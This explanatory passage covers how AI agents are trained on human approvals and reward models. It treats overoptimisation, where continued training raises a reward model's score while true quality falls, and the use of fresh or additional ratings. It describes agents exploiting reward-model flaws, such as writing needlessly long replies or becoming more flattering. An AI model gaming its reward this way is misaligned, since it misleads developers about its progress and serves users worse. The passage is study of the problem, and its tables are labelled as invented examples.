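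Corrêa and colleagues also prove that training only on approved solutions is a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. When users decide what to approve, their habits therefore become the agent's reward, whether or not the developer intended it. Suppose half of an agent's messages are long, and users keep long messages 20% more often than equally good short ones. If each new version of the agent learns only from the messages users kept from the previous version, the share of long messages will rise to 55% after one round and 71% after five.

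### When more training makes an agent worse

An agent that trains for too long against the same reward model can start to get worse, which is called overoptimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens. Since the experiment needed far more ratings than they could afford to buy, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. For reinforcement learning, they found that

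true reward = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the divergence between the trained model and the starting model, and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence measures how much the model's behaviour has changed. When it is 4, a typical output of the trained model is about 55 times more likely than it was before training. The number α sets how quickly true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors offset that rise. This β is unrelated to the one in direct preference optimisation.

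The table shows an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.5. The starting model has a true reward of 0.

| Distance from the starting model (d) | Divergence (d²) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 64 | −0.32 |

True reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), or about 2.7 in this example. Once d passes about 7.4, the agent is worse than before training. The score from the smaller reward model keeps rising, so a developer who watches only that score will think the agent is steadily improving. Meta's twelfth version is a real example, which did unusually well with the reward model but badly with users.

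The decline happens because optimisation leads the agent to produce outputs unlike any the raters saw. Suppose longer messages were usually better in the shop's training data because they explained the policy. The reward model may learn to score longer messages higher, which works until the agent starts writing three-page replies to simple questions.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training data generally helped too. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model did not make the agent better at a given distance from that model. It worked much like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. Methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula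 fits them.

The "true" reward in these experiments is a model of people's choices, so the curve doesn't measure errors that raters share. If people prefer flattery, an agent could become more flattering along the whole curve, even where its "true" reward appears to rise.

### Fresh ratings between rounds

New ratings can correct a reward model where it has started to fail, because people are judging the updated agent's output. For example, if the agent writes a three-page message about a kettle lid, raters can reject it.

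Gao and colleagues' formula gives a forecast of how much this should help. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, true reward becomes

d(α − β log d + β log k)

In the example, going to d = 8 in one round gives −0.32. Four rounds that each cover a distance of 2 would add 1.31 each, or 5.2 in total, assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. On those assumptions, gains would continue as long as the developer paid for new ratings, but Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become too short.

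Wolf and colleagues tested four repeated rounds with small language models, again using a large reward model in place of people, and collected preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. In the first round, true reward fell below zero when the agent moved far from its starting point. By the fourth, it stayed positive at similar distances if the researchers restarted the agent from its original state each round. Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and none of the methods they tried eliminated overoptimisation.

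The most reliable approach was to train each new reward model on all the ratings collected so far and restart the agent from its original state. When the researchers instead continued from the latest agent, using a sample of old and new ratings, the agent never recovered from overoptimisation in the early rounds. Gao and colleagues' forecast assumes that each round continues from the last, so it may be too optimistic unless the developer stops each round before true reward begins to fall.

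The experiment also gives some evidence that new ratings are more useful than old ones. Reward models trained only on the latest round's ratings had no more data than the first reward model, yet they still prevented the collapse. Using all the ratings worked even better, but this gave the fourth reward model about four times as much data as the first. To separate the effect of newer ratings from the effect of more ratings, the researchers would also have had to collect four rounds' worth of ratings on the original agent alone.

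### How much additional ratings help

Collecting more ratings of the same kind brings quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the largest true gain each could produce. The gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The table breaks down the total improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons under this rule.

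| Comparisons | Number added | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 600 to 6,000 | 5,400 | 41% |
| 6,000 to 60,000 | 54,000 | 36% |
| 60,000 to 300,000 | 240,000 | 23% |

A thousand comparisons in the first group therefore add about 80 times as much as a thousand in the last. The researchers explain the pattern by comparing training to picking the best of many candidates. The best of a hundred random replies is usually much better than the best of ten, but improving by the same amount again takes far more than another hundred replies.

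Their theory also implies a limit on how far a developer can safely optimise. The largest possible gain depends on the smaller of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and the square root of the divergence. Ten times as many comparisons therefore allow the divergence to grow by only about 2.3 before further optimisation stops helping.

The √(log M) rule explained 99% of the variation in the main experiment, but a simple logarithm did almost as well, so the exact formula matters less than the steep decline in returns. The pattern remained when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the comparison answers. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to make the comparisons and have not tested the rule with people. If human raters share a mistake, additional ratings could be worth even less than the table suggests.

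The researchers added comparisons by adding new prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the gains partly reflect a wider range of tasks. A shop that collected another 10,000 ratings of kettle refunds might gain less than the rule predicts. The researchers also collected all the comparisons on one fixed model before training began. Their result is therefore a reason not to buy hundreds of thousands of similar ratings at once, but it doesn't show that a few thousand ratings of the agent's latest version would be wasted.

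### Whether automatic checks can replace people

Some researchers argue that people remain necessary because many goals have no automatic test. Dong and colleagues point out that no program can generally determine whether an agent's action in an open-ended setting achieved what the user wanted. They rely on professionals who fix the agent's mistakes because they are responsible for the result. On X, for example, people have to decide whether a joke needs a correction, even though a program can check whether a link works.

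The opposing view is that automatic checks and AI feedback now provide most of the improvement. Corrêa and colleagues' model improved for several generations without any human ratings, and *Qwen-CUA* had its agent practise on tasks that a program could check. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar cycle for agents that receive only text from their surroundings, such as error messages. The model learns from records of these interactions, then returns to work and collects better ones. The *MolmoWeb* experiments, in which human demonstrations added little to AI runs, also support this view.

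The evidence for automatic feedback is strongest where the rules are complete, as in puzzles, or the result is easy to inspect, as in many coding and web tasks. Some systems that need no paid raters still depend on human judgement. JD.com's agent learns from what customers buy and complain about, and models trained on WildChat learn from users' replies. These methods save the cost of labelling, but the systems can learn ordinary users' mistakes.

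To measure what human ratings contribute, a developer would have to train four versions of an agent from the same base model. Suppose the shop did this and got the following results on the same set of new complaints.

| Training | Complaints resolved correctly |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 60% |
| Human ratings only | 68% |
| Automatic checks only | 75% |
| Both | 78% |

Human ratings add 8 points on their own but only 3 on top of the automatic checks, so whether automatic feedback provides "most of the gain" depends partly on which kind the developer adds first. Neither Meta's nor Airbnb's published results include all four versions (no feedback, each kind alone, and both together).

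An average can also hide where the 3 points come from. A program can confirm that the refund reached the right account, so more human ratings of that step would add almost nothing. The improvement might come entirely from complaints where the returns policy is unclear. If so, the shop should send those complaints to people and let the program check the payments.
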